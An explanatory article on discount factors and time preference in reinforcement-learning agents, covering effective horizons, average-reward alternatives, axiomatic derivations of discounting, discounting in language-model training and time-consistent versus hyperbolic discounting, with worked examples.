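# Time discounting and temporal preferences in reinforcement-learning agents

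## What does it mean for a learning agent to have a time preference?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The rewards arrive at different times, so whoever sets up the training has to decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Economists speak of time preference when people make the corresponding trade, giving up part of a later benefit to have something sooner. For a learning agent, the term is ambiguous. It can refer to the designers' rule for weighting rewards over time, a pattern in the agent's choices, or how far ahead the agent's learned goals lie, and these three may not match.

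### A corridor with two exits

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares discount factors in a corridor of five cells, and the same corridor is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. The two end cells are exits. Entering the bottom exit pays a reward of 1, and nothing else pays anything. The cell that the agent occupies is the state, a move up or down is the action, and the number that comes back after each move is the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for example "always go down". The return is the weighted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

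Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows a given policy. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

The return at each step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. Many learning algorithms rely on this to work out the value of a state from the values of its neighbours. With γ = 0.9, going down the corridor is worth 1 from the cell next to the exit that gives the reward, 0.9 from the middle cell, and 0.81 from the top cell. An agent in the middle cell should go straight down, because going up first and then turning round adds two moves and lowers its return to 0.9³, about 0.73.

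Discounting no longer guides the agent when γ is 1 or 0. With γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1, since the agent can eventually reach the exit either way. With γ = 0, only the last move has any value, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, its return is 10, the same as the undiscounted sum of ten such rewards. This is the reason for the usual rule of thumb that the effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps.

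The rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) gives a horizon of about 100 steps when γ = 0.99, but later rewards still count. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and all the steps beyond the hundredth together hold the same 37% of the total. *AIXIjs* (2017) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both define the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For a constant discount factor, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. If ε is 5%, the horizon at γ = 0.99 is 299 steps, about three times the rule of thumb.

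| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2,995 |

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes explicit that the discount factor, which applies per step, is part of the objective and has no fixed relation to the physical time between decisions. In Murphy's example, a machine that acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95 looks about 2 seconds ahead. If an engineer makes it act twice as often without changing γ, it looks about 1 second ahead. Murphy also offers another reading, in which the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, so the agent can expect it to last roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. It is disputed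 whether either reading makes γ a preference or whether γ is mainly a device for keeping the computation manageable.

An episode is a stretch of interaction with a start and an end, over which training adds up the reward. In the corridor, for example, a run stops at an exit and the next one starts afresh. A continuing task never ends or resets, and all later rewards count. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management and content recommendation as examples. The designer can set γ to 1 in a finite episode, but in a continuing task the undiscounted sum may be infinite, so the designer needs either a γ below 1 or a different objective.

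The main alternative to the discounted return is average reward, the long-run reward per step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) compares the two. Average reward needs no discount factor and ignores any finite delay. For example, a policy that earns nothing for a thousand steps and 1 per step afterwards scores the same as one that earns 1 per step from the start.

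Ending an episode at a fixed step also weights rewards by time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats a fixed end as a special case of discounting in which the weights drop to zero from some step on. An agent with γ = 1 in a 50-step episode therefore has an objective that weights rewards at all 50 steps equally and excludes any later rewards.

### Three meanings that can come apart

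A designer who sets γ = 0.99 fixes how the training objective weights rewards over time. This is a fact about the set-up that can be checked in a configuration file, and it stays true whatever the agent ends up doing.

An agent's revealed time preference is the weighting of sooner against later outcomes that best fits its observed choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Engineers typically take the objective as given and compute a policy from it, while economists who estimate structural models start from the choices and try to recover the objective behind them.

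That second job is hard even in the corridor, because "always go down" is the best policy for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. An observer could watch the agent walk to the rewarded exit repeatedly and learn almost nothing about its patience. To distinguish agents with different discount factors, the observer has to offer a trade-off, such as a side door that gives a reward of 0.5 at once while the exit gives 1 after a wait. An agent that maximizes its return under γ = 0.9 will wait six steps for the full reward but not seven. Under γ = 0.99, it will wait up to 68.

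Time preference can also refer to how far into the future the agent's learned goals extend, if it has anything that deserves to be called a goal. Neither the configuration file nor a curve fitted to the agent's choices is enough to determine this.

The three can diverge widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a designer trains a greenhouse robot with γ = 0.9 and gives it a small reward each time it waters a dry plant. Fruit appears 200 steps after watering, so its weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than a billionth, and it has practically no effect on training. The robot still learns to water, and it keeps watering after the designer turns the rewards off.

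Suppose a visitor who doesn't know about the watering reward sees the robot leave a job worth 1 to its owner and water plants instead, whose fruit will be worth 10 two hundred steps later. If the visitor assumes that the robot is weighing these two outcomes, the choice makes sense only if γ is at least 0.989. That value gives an effective horizon of nearly 90 steps, but the robot was trained with a horizon of ten.

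The robot's aim may have nothing to do with fruit. It may only have a habit of watering, or an aim that extends no further than wet soil. But a robot that had picked up an aim about the harvest would water real plants in the same way. Plastic plants would help to distinguish these cases. A robot that had an aim about fruit and knew enough to recognise plastic should leave them dry, while a robot with only the habit would probably water them too. The visitor calculated the estimate of 0.989 correctly, but from a wrong assumption about what the robot was choosing between. Observers can easily make the same mistake with any system whose training history they don't know.

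Conversely, an agent with a far-sighted objective could look shortsighted because it failed to learn what the objective called for. Wan and colleagues tested five well-known algorithms on continuing tasks, mostly simulated robots and Atari games, and all of them did poorly when the discount factor was large. If an agent from such a run looked shortsighted, it would be a mistake to infer a low γ from its behaviour.

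A time preference can depend on whether an event is past or future, as well as on how far away it is. Near bias is caring more about what is close in time than about what is distant. Future bias is preferring, other things equal, that good experiences lie in the future and bad ones in the past. Philosophers disagree about whether future bias is rational.

### Where language models fit

A language model trained by reinforcement learning fits the same description once we choose what counts as a step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual mapping. The action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the environment only appends the chosen token. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's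 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of possible tokens at 32,000 to 128,000.

An episode is one full response. The reward is typically zero until the end, when either a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, or a second model, trained on human comparisons between answers, scores the response. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because the episode is finite.

A step can also be defined in other ways. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes older preference-based training as a single-step problem in which the whole response is one action. With only one step, there is no later reward for γ to discount. For agents that call tools and act on the results, the natural step is often a turn, which consists of one complete model output and the environment's response. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides each episode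 into turns and each turn into tokens, and assigns the only reward to the last token of the episode.

The choice of step matters a lot because these episodes are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports single responses of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents commonly take from 10 to over 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the final reward of a 64-turn run keeps roughly half its weight at the start. With γ = 0.99 per token, it keeps effectively none, and even γ = 0.9999 per token would shrink it to about two millionths. A reported γ therefore means very little unless the reader knows what counts as a step.

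With γ = 1 and a single mark at the end, the objective is indifferent between a correct answer after 500 tokens and a correct answer after 30,000. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the return is then just the probability of success. They trained models with γ slightly below 1, discounting the reward for correctness by the number of reasoning tokens. For γ close to 1, the objective becomes approximately

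p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts. Accuracy dominates, and among equally accurate policies the shorter one wins. On several sets of mathematics problems their models gave substantially shorter answers, with accuracy that matched the undiscounted baseline.

Lowering γ can change which behaviour has the higher discounted return. At γ = 0.999, a careful solution that is always right after 100 tokens has a higher return than a guess that is right 80% of the time after 10 tokens, about 0.90 against 0.79. At γ = 0.99, the guess has the higher return, 0.72 against 0.37. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a case in which the discount factor visibly affected a model's behaviour, in a way consistent with this arithmetic. With a lower discount factor on the correctness reward, the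 model branched more often in its reasoning and quickly dropped approaches that did not seem to lead immediately to a correct answer.

A per-token discount factor concerns how a language model uses tokens. Money next month or a harvest next year appears in a training episode, if at all, only as something the text is about, so setting γ to 1 per token doesn't determine how the model will trade one against the other. Before reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues describe, the model learns to predict the next token across a massive and varied body of text. People with views about waiting wrote much of that text, and the model may well have absorbed some of those views before anyone chose a discount factor.

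## Is the discount factor a preference or a computing device?

An agent trained with γ = 0.75 can pass up a task that yields twice as much reward per step because the reward comes too late. This is what the designer wants if they value late rewards that little, but it is a mistake if they chose 0.75 because it made training faster. The value of γ is the same in both cases, and the reasons for discounting in reinforcement learning have mostly been practical, so it is risky to read γ as anyone's time preference without knowing why it was chosen.

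### Two loops and a threshold

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, corrects an older example in which an agent at a junction chooses between two loops. The printer loop takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last step, an average of 1 per step. The mail loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last step, an average of 2 per step. Both loops lead back to the junction, and the task never ends. (The paper prints the larger reward as 10, but its averages and threshold are correct only if the reward is 20.)

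Let P be the discounted value, at the junction, of always taking the printer loop. The reward arrives on the fifth step, so its weight is γ⁴, and after five steps the agent is back where it started. Therefore P = 5γ⁴ + γ⁵P, which gives

P = 5γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵).

The same reasoning for the mail loop gives M = 20γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰). Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), dividing M by P gives 4γ⁵ / (1 + γ⁵). The mail loop has the higher value when this ratio is above 1. This happens when 3γ⁵ > 1, so when γ is above 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803.

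| γ | Printer loop, value at the junction | Mail loop, value at the junction | Better loop under this γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.59 | Printer |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 | Printer |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | Mail |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 | Mail |

A discount factor of 0.99 is high enough for the loops in this table, but not for much longer ones. If the short loop takes n steps and the long one 2n, with the same ratio of rewards, the threshold becomes 3^(−1/n). For n = 50 it is about 0.978. Once the short loop takes 110 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses the printer again and gives up half the reward it could get.

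### What discounting does for the designer

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of the problem from discounting that is part of the solution method. Discounting is part of the problem when a later reward really is worth less. The standard example is money that could earn interest, where a γ of 0.95 per year corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, or about 5.3%. Some people also prefer to have good things sooner, and a designer may want an agent built for them to act on that preference.

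The discount factor can also represent a risk in the problem itself, such as an engine failure that ends the run. If 1−γ is the chance that the run ends after each step, the agent survives to collect a reward t steps ahead with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the random end then equals the discounted return. An agent that maximizes this sum need not care when a reward arrives, only whether it does. The equality assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. If a robot breaks down more often on stairs than on flat floors, a single γ will be wrong for at least one of them.

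In most training set-ups the problem itself has no discount factor, and the designer adds γ for the sake of the algorithm. The simplest reason is to keep the sum of rewards finite in a continuing task. Schneckenreither remarks in a footnote that this motive differs from that of economists, who often discount because of interest rates.

Discounting also makes the calculation of values converge. Many algorithms start with a guess v(s) at the value of every state and improve it by repeating the Bellman update:

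new v(s) = the largest value, over the available actions, of [immediate reward + γ × expected v(next state)].

If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, their bracketed sums for a given action differ by at most γD, because the immediate reward is the same under both. If no action's sum differs by more than γD, neither does the largest sum, so the guesses differ by at most γD after one update, γ²D after two, and so on. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The true values are the only guess that the update leaves unchanged, so repeated updates make every other guess converge to them.

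How fast repeated updates shrink the error in the value estimates depends on γ. The error is certain to fall to 1% of its starting size within 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and within 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 there is no such guarantee. If the estimates are too high by 10 in every state of a continuing task, they are still too high by 10 after the update.

The last computational reason for discounting is to reduce noise. An agent usually has to estimate returns from a limited number of runs, and rewards far in the future depend on many chance events. If each reward carries independent noise with variance 1, the return has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ gives steadier estimates, but they are no longer estimates of the undiscounted return.

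All of these computational reasons would apply to a designer who was completely indifferent to when rewards arrive.

### Starting from preferences instead

Economists can derive γ from assumptions about a person's preferences. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axiomatic account of discounted utility in 1960, as Pitis recounts in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Koopmans's best-known axiom, stationarity, applies to two streams of consumption with the same first period. A person who prefers one stream must still prefer it when that period is removed and all later consumption moves one period earlier. Later versions add that what happens in one period doesn't affect how the person ranks outcomes in the others. Assumptions like these lead to a weighted sum in which each period's weight is a constant fraction, γ, of the previous period's, so γ is a property of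 the person's preferences.

Pitis doubts that this carries over to agents in general. Most of the economic results assume that outcomes are certain. Assuming that periods are independent also rules out cases where the value of what happens in one period depends on what happens in another, as the value of building the first half of a bridge depends on building the second.

Pitis therefore proposes a new set of seven axioms for an agent acting in an uncertain environment. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee that a single numerical utility can represent the agent's ranking of uncertain futures. The fifth requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from its current state. The sixth is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it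 takes the present action. The seventh is a mild form of impatience.

The sixth axiom does most of the work. The agent has one utility for plans as seen before an action and another for plans as seen after it, and the axiom makes both rank the plans alike. In expected utility theory, two utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a stretch and a shift. So for every state s and action a,

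utility before acting = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × expected utility after acting.

The shift R(s,a) behaves as a reward and the stretch Γ(s,a) as a discount factor. But the argument doesn't require Γ to be the same for every state and action, or to stay below 1. The impatience axiom requires only that the weight on future rewards shrinks in the long run. For example, a factor of 1.2 on one step is acceptable if a factor of 0.5 always follows it, since together they multiply that weight by 0.6.

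Pitis argues for letting the discount factor vary with the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with assigned utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, and none of the assignments looks irrational. With a fixed γ, however, the jumping routes determine the value of a single step on the high path, which in turn determines the value of walking that path forever. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that no fixed γ below 1 resolves the conflict. Letting γ vary can resolve it, because each move then has both a reward and a discount to adjust.

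Pitis has a second result that qualifies this one. For preferences that satisfy the axioms, exactly one ordinary problem with a given form of fixed discounting, the "optimizing MDP", has optimal values that match the true utility of the best policy. The errors are in the values of worse policies, such as staying on the high path. An agent that always finds the best policy would lose nothing, but real agents often don't find it and have to choose among policies whose utilities the fixed γ misstates.

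Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build on this work and also derive the discount from preferences. They consider adding the same step before each of two histories, A and B. Their axiom is that the agent's preference for "the step, then A" over "the step, then B" is γ times as strong as its preference for A over B, where γ may depend on the step. A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so they state the axiom using gambles. For γ = 1, the gamble is a coin flip between A and B, and the agent is indifferent to which of the two has the extra step in front, even if it likes A far better. If the agent likes A better and would rather have the extra step in front of B, its γ for that step is below 1.

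They prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom together with the four of expected utility theory exactly when its utility has the form

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history).

The preferences determine whether the resulting objective is a discounted sum, an average or a plain total over an episode. Here γ stays between 0 and 1, unlike in Pitis's work.

So it makes sense to treat a discount factor as a preference if somebody derived γ from a ranking of outcomes, but people don't usually arrive at 0.99 that way. These results also don't show that rationality requires a fixed γ. Pitis knows of no study, including his own, that justifies the standard fixed-γ model directly from axioms as a general account of rational choice. The model doesn't describe people well either. Pitis cites a 2002 review by three economists which concluded that the discounted utility model "has little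 empirical support", partly because people's discount rates change with the delay.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

If the designer wants high reward over the long run and discounts only for convenience, the obvious advice is to set γ high. David Blackwell made this precise in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is a critical value γ* below 1 such that, whenever γ* ≤ γ < 1, no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. At the junction, the Blackwell optimal policy is the mail loop, and γ* is 0.803.

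Some preference for sooner reward remains under Blackwell optimality. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, one loop gives repeating rewards of 2, 0 and the other gives repeating rewards of 0, 2. Both have an average reward of 1. The first has the higher discounted value for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so only the first is Blackwell optimal. The difference is 2/(1+γ), which approaches 1 rather than 0 as γ approaches 1.

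γ* is hard to find because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, as the stretched loops showed, and an agent can't determine that before it has learned its environment. Dewanto and Gallagher report that γ* is hard to determine even when every transition probability and reward is known. When they computed it for three families of small problems, it changed irregularly with the number of states and with the size of one reward. Schneckenreither cites a proof by Schwartz that for any fixed γ below 1, however close, there can be a problem in which standard discounted learning misses the best policy.

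Setting γ above γ* can slow learning. In a grid-navigation task where γ* was about 0.83, Dewanto and Gallagher found that Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, learned more slowly with higher values of γ and settled on worse policies with lower ones. A value near γ* gave both a good policy and fast learning.

Schneckenreither explains part of the slowdown by splitting a discounted value into three parts:

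discounted value = average reward/(1−γ) + bias + error term.

The bias is the extra total reward the agent gets from starting in one state rather than another, and the error term vanishes as γ approaches 1. The average reward is usually the same from every state, so the first part can't help the agent choose, yet it becomes very large as γ approaches 1. In the example with alternating payments, at γ = 0.99, the better action has a value of 100.502 and the worse one 100.482, so a neural network that estimates values to within 1% can't tell them apart.

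### An identity in which γ drops out

A designer could try to avoid this problem by scoring each policy by its discounted value, averaged over states and weighted by how often the policy visits them. But the choice of γ then has no effect on which policy scores highest.

To see this, let d(s) be the share of steps that a policy spends in state s in the long run. These shares have a special property: if the chance of being in each state is given by d now, it is given by d after the next step as well. Write P(s,s′) for the probability that the policy leads from s to s′, and r(s) for the expected reward in s. The average reward of the policy is r̄ = Σ d(s)r(s). Its discounted value in each state is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

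v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s,s′)v(s′), summed over s′.

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. The left side becomes the average value, V̄ = Σ d(s)v(s). On the right, the rewards add up to r̄. The remaining term is γ times the average value one step later, and since the shares are the same one step later, that is γV̄. So

V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, and therefore V̄ = r̄/(1−γ).

A policy's average discounted value is its average reward multiplied by 1/(1−γ). For a fixed γ, this factor is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest average value is also the one with the highest average reward. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make this identity central to their case against discounting in continuing tasks.

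Some discounted algorithms fail to maximize average reward at some values of γ, as the two loops show. At γ = 0.75, the average value is 1/0.25 = 4 over the states of the printer loop and 8 over those of the mail loop, as the identity requires. Yet an agent that compares values at the junction chooses the printer loop, which is worth 2.07 there, over the mail loop, which is worth 1.59. The mail loop's high average comes from the states just before the reward, but the agent chooses at the junction, where the reward is still ten steps away. Q-learning and similar algorithms compare actions from the agent's current state, so changing γ can change the problem they solve, as Naik and colleagues point out.

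### Is discounted control an optimization problem?

Naik and colleagues go further and argue that discounted control of continuing tasks isn't an optimization problem when the agent uses function approximation. Function approximation represents a policy or value function with a formula that has adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, because there are too many states for a table. Such a formula can't represent every policy.

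A small invented example shows the problem. A machine alternates between states X and Y whatever it does. Pressing left gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and pressing right gives 0 in X and 1.1 in Y. The best policy is to press left in X and right in Y. But suppose the machine's network can't tell the two states apart, so it has to behave the same way in both. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

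| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 5.21 | 5.79 | 5.50 | 0.55 |

Under the usual definition, an optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy from every state. Always left is better from X and always right is better from Y, so neither is optimal, and choosing at random between the buttons doesn't help. When an agent can represent every policy, some policy is best from all states at once, as Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959. With a restricted set of policies, there is usually no such policy. An optimization problem needs one number for each policy so that any two can be compared, but the usual definition of discounted optimality gives each policy a separate number for every state, which explains the paper's title. Naik and colleagues recommend average reward,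 which gives one number per policy and here selects always right. Their argument doesn't apply to episodic tasks, because the total reward of an episode is already a single number.

The natural reply is to specify where the agent starts. Given a probability for each starting state, each policy has a single expected discounted value from the start. Dewanto and Gallagher give this objective for discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to raise its expected return. If the machine always starts in X, the policy "always left" is optimal, with a value of 5.26 against 5.21. It remains optimal as long as more than about 95% of runs start in X.

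Naik and colleagues anticipated the reply and object that it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". A continuing task may never return to its starting states. In the example, the machine spends half its time in Y wherever it starts, and the always-right policy earns 10% more per step for as long as it runs. Maximizing the objective sacrifices that gain for a reward on the first step.

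This is a good objection to the objective, but it presupposes that there is one. With a fixed start-state distribution, discounted control is an optimization problem, so the paper's title is too strong. The more useful lesson is that discounting from the start commits the designer to a real time preference, in which the first steps of the agent's life count most, even though the moment it starts may not matter to anyone. A designer who holds that preference can be content with the "always left" policy, but one who added γ for convergence has adopted the preference by accident.

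### When a lower γ helps a patient designer

When data is limited, a designer who cares about the long run can sometimes do better by setting γ below γ*. Suppose a few unlucky runs lead an agent to estimate that a certain corridor gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever, when it actually gives nothing. At γ = 0.99 the agent values the corridor at 10, so it passes up a real, one-off reward of 5 to go there. At γ = 0.9 it values the corridor at only 1 and takes the 5, so the lower γ reduces the harm from an error the agent had no way to detect.

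Dewanto and Gallagher describe a result of this kind by Petrik and Scherrer from 2008. Using a γ that is too low has a cost, and Petrik and Scherrer put an upper limit on it:

(γ* − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)).

For γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is 90 times the largest reward, but this is the worst case. A lower γ also shrinks the error in the agent's value estimates. Petrik and Scherrer argue that when most steps give no reward, the estimates improve by more than the objective deteriorates, so a γ below γ* is likely to perform better. The loss also doesn't rise steadily as γ falls, because the same policy can be optimal in several separate ranges of γ.

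In machine learning, a regularizer is anything that keeps a learner from fitting the noise in a small data set. Jiang and colleagues in 2015 and Amit and colleagues in 2020 argued that a lower discount factor works as a regularizer. If a designer chose γ = 0.9 for that reason, the value reflects how much data there was and how noisy it was. With more data, the same designer might choose 0.99 without having changed their view of the future.

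How researchers score their agents is often better evidence of what they want than the discount factor they use in training. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that researchers typically train with a discount and then report the undiscounted return over the last stretch of training. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about most leading algorithms and call the discounted objective a "crutch". Researchers who preferred sooner rewards would presumably report discounted returns.

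### Training without a discount factor

If γ is only a computing device, agents may be able to learn without it. Adamczyk and colleagues start with a simulated swimming robot, a task on which discounted methods are known to struggle. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, fails at this task with the common default of γ = 0.99. It succeeds when γ is carefully tuned, but its results, averaged over 30 random seeds, are still quite sensitive to the exact value. The researchers' own version of the algorithm maximizes the reward per step directly, so it has no γ to tune.

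They tested it on standard simulated control tasks against three earlier average-reward algorithms and report that it achieved higher average reward. Because the comparison included only average-reward methods, it doesn't settle whether dropping γ beats tuning γ well. On that question, they cite earlier work in which average-reward versions of two standard algorithms did better than the discounted originals, especially on long-horizon tasks.

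Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, compare average-reward learning with discounting. They study goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can permanently violate, and translate them into average-reward objectives for an agent that learns in a single uninterrupted run. In continuing tasks, their method reliably converged to optimal policies, even where earlier methods failed, and they report that it was more effective than discounting-based methods. In episodic tasks, its training time was only competitive, but it needed no resets.

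Schneckenreither's algorithm keeps a discount factor but relies on it less. It estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it, so a large common term no longer hides the differences between actions. It then compares actions using a factor at or near 1, and uses a lower one, such as 0.8, only to break ties. On three test problems, including one about whether to admit arriving customers to a queue, the algorithm found the optimal policy each time, and standard discounted learning did not.

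Average-reward methods lack the contraction that discounting provides, so their convergence proofs need an assumption about the environment, usually that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues relax this assumption to allow some states that the agent will eventually leave for good whatever it does. The relaxed assumption still rules out an environment where a robot can either stay on a ledge indefinitely or fall off and never get back up.

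## When does an agent change its mind merely because time has passed?

An agent with a fixed γ may be very impatient, but it never drops a plan just because the time to act has come. Under most other rules for discounting delays, an agent can stop preferring the option it planned to choose, even though it has learned nothing new and the rewards on offer are the same.

### 100 or 110

Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that a rational agent can reverse its preference in this way if it has the wrong kind of discount function. One such function is hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+kt). With k = 0.2 per day, the agent at first values the $110 at $15.28 and the $100 at $14.29, so it prefers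 the $110. Thirty days later, it values the $110 at $91.67 and the $100 at the full $100, so it prefers the $100.

| Day of evaluation | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | 110 |
| Day 25 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 | Neither |
| Day 30 | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | 100 |

The extra day lowers the reward's weight by a larger percentage when that day is closer. Seen from day 0, the weight falls from 1/7 to 1/7.2, a loss of about 3%. Seen from day 30, it falls from 1 to 1/1.2, a loss of about 17%. A 10% larger reward makes up for a 3% loss but not for a 17% loss.

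An agent with a fixed discount factor γ doesn't change its preference between a reward of 100 on day 30 and one of 110 on day 31, because the extra day always multiplies the weight by γ. The agent compares 100γ³⁰ with 110γ³¹ on day 0, and 100 with 110γ on day 30. Dividing both day-0 values by γ³⁰ gives the day-30 values, so their order can't change. The agent prefers the 110 on both days if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the 100 on both days if γ is lower.

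### Which discount rules are time-consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter let the agent have a separate list of weights for every time at which it evaluates its options. Write wₖ(t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ × w₁(t) for all t ≥ k.

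For an agent never to change its mind merely because time has passed, its later discount weights must be a rescaled copy of the original ones. Rescaling changes no comparison between plans. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, there will be some pair of nearly balanced rewards on those dates for which the agent plans to take one and later chooses the other.

If the weights on rewards depend only on the delay, a fixed γ is the only rule that keeps an agent from changing its mind merely because time has passed, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Two rewards that are six and five steps away will be five and four steps away one step later, so the ratio between their weights must be the same for both pairs of delays. The same is true at every other delay, so each extra step must multiply the weight by the same number.

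Other rules can also be consistent if their weights depend on the agent's age. For example, an agent could weight a reward at step t of its life by 1/t². At step 100, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000, about half lies within the next 1,000. The agent grows more patient with age but never reverses a plan, because the weight of each date stays the same throughout its life. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a rule that is consistent and has a growing horizon.

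An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can change its plan merely because time has passed, and it may end up with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows while it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one plans to wait one step for the larger reward. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it never collects anything. An agent that instead discounts by γ = 0.9 per step collects 3/4 at the third step.

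Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead in a game discount this way, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward delay like this. They also prove that the loss from changing plans is small if the weights change little from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ cause little loss.

### Naive, sophisticated and precommitting agents

A naive agent assumes that it will later carry out its present plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and plans around those preferences. A precommitting agent settles the plan at the start and sticks to it. Suppose all three discount hyperbolically with k = 0.2, and on day 0 someone offers to lock in the later payment for a fee of 5, deducted from the 110.

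| Agent | What it expects on day 0 | What it does | Payment | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To wait for the 110 | Declines the lock, then takes the 100 | 100 on day 30 | 14.3 |
| Sophisticated | To take the 100 unless something stops it | Buys the lock | 105 on day 31 | 14.6 |
| Precommitting | To wait for the 110 | Declines the lock and waits | 110 on day 31 | 15.3 |

The sophisticated agent would give up as much as about 7.1 for the lock. Without one, its foresight doesn't help here, and it takes the 100, just as the naive agent does.

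Foresight can still help an agent that can't bind its later choices, if the agent can avoid the temptation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated hyperbolic agents on a grid where a small reward lay near the route to a large one. The naive agent set out for the large reward but stopped at the small one when it came close. The sophisticated agent took a longer and more dangerous route around the small reward. An observer who didn't know the reason for this detour might well mistake it for a planning error.

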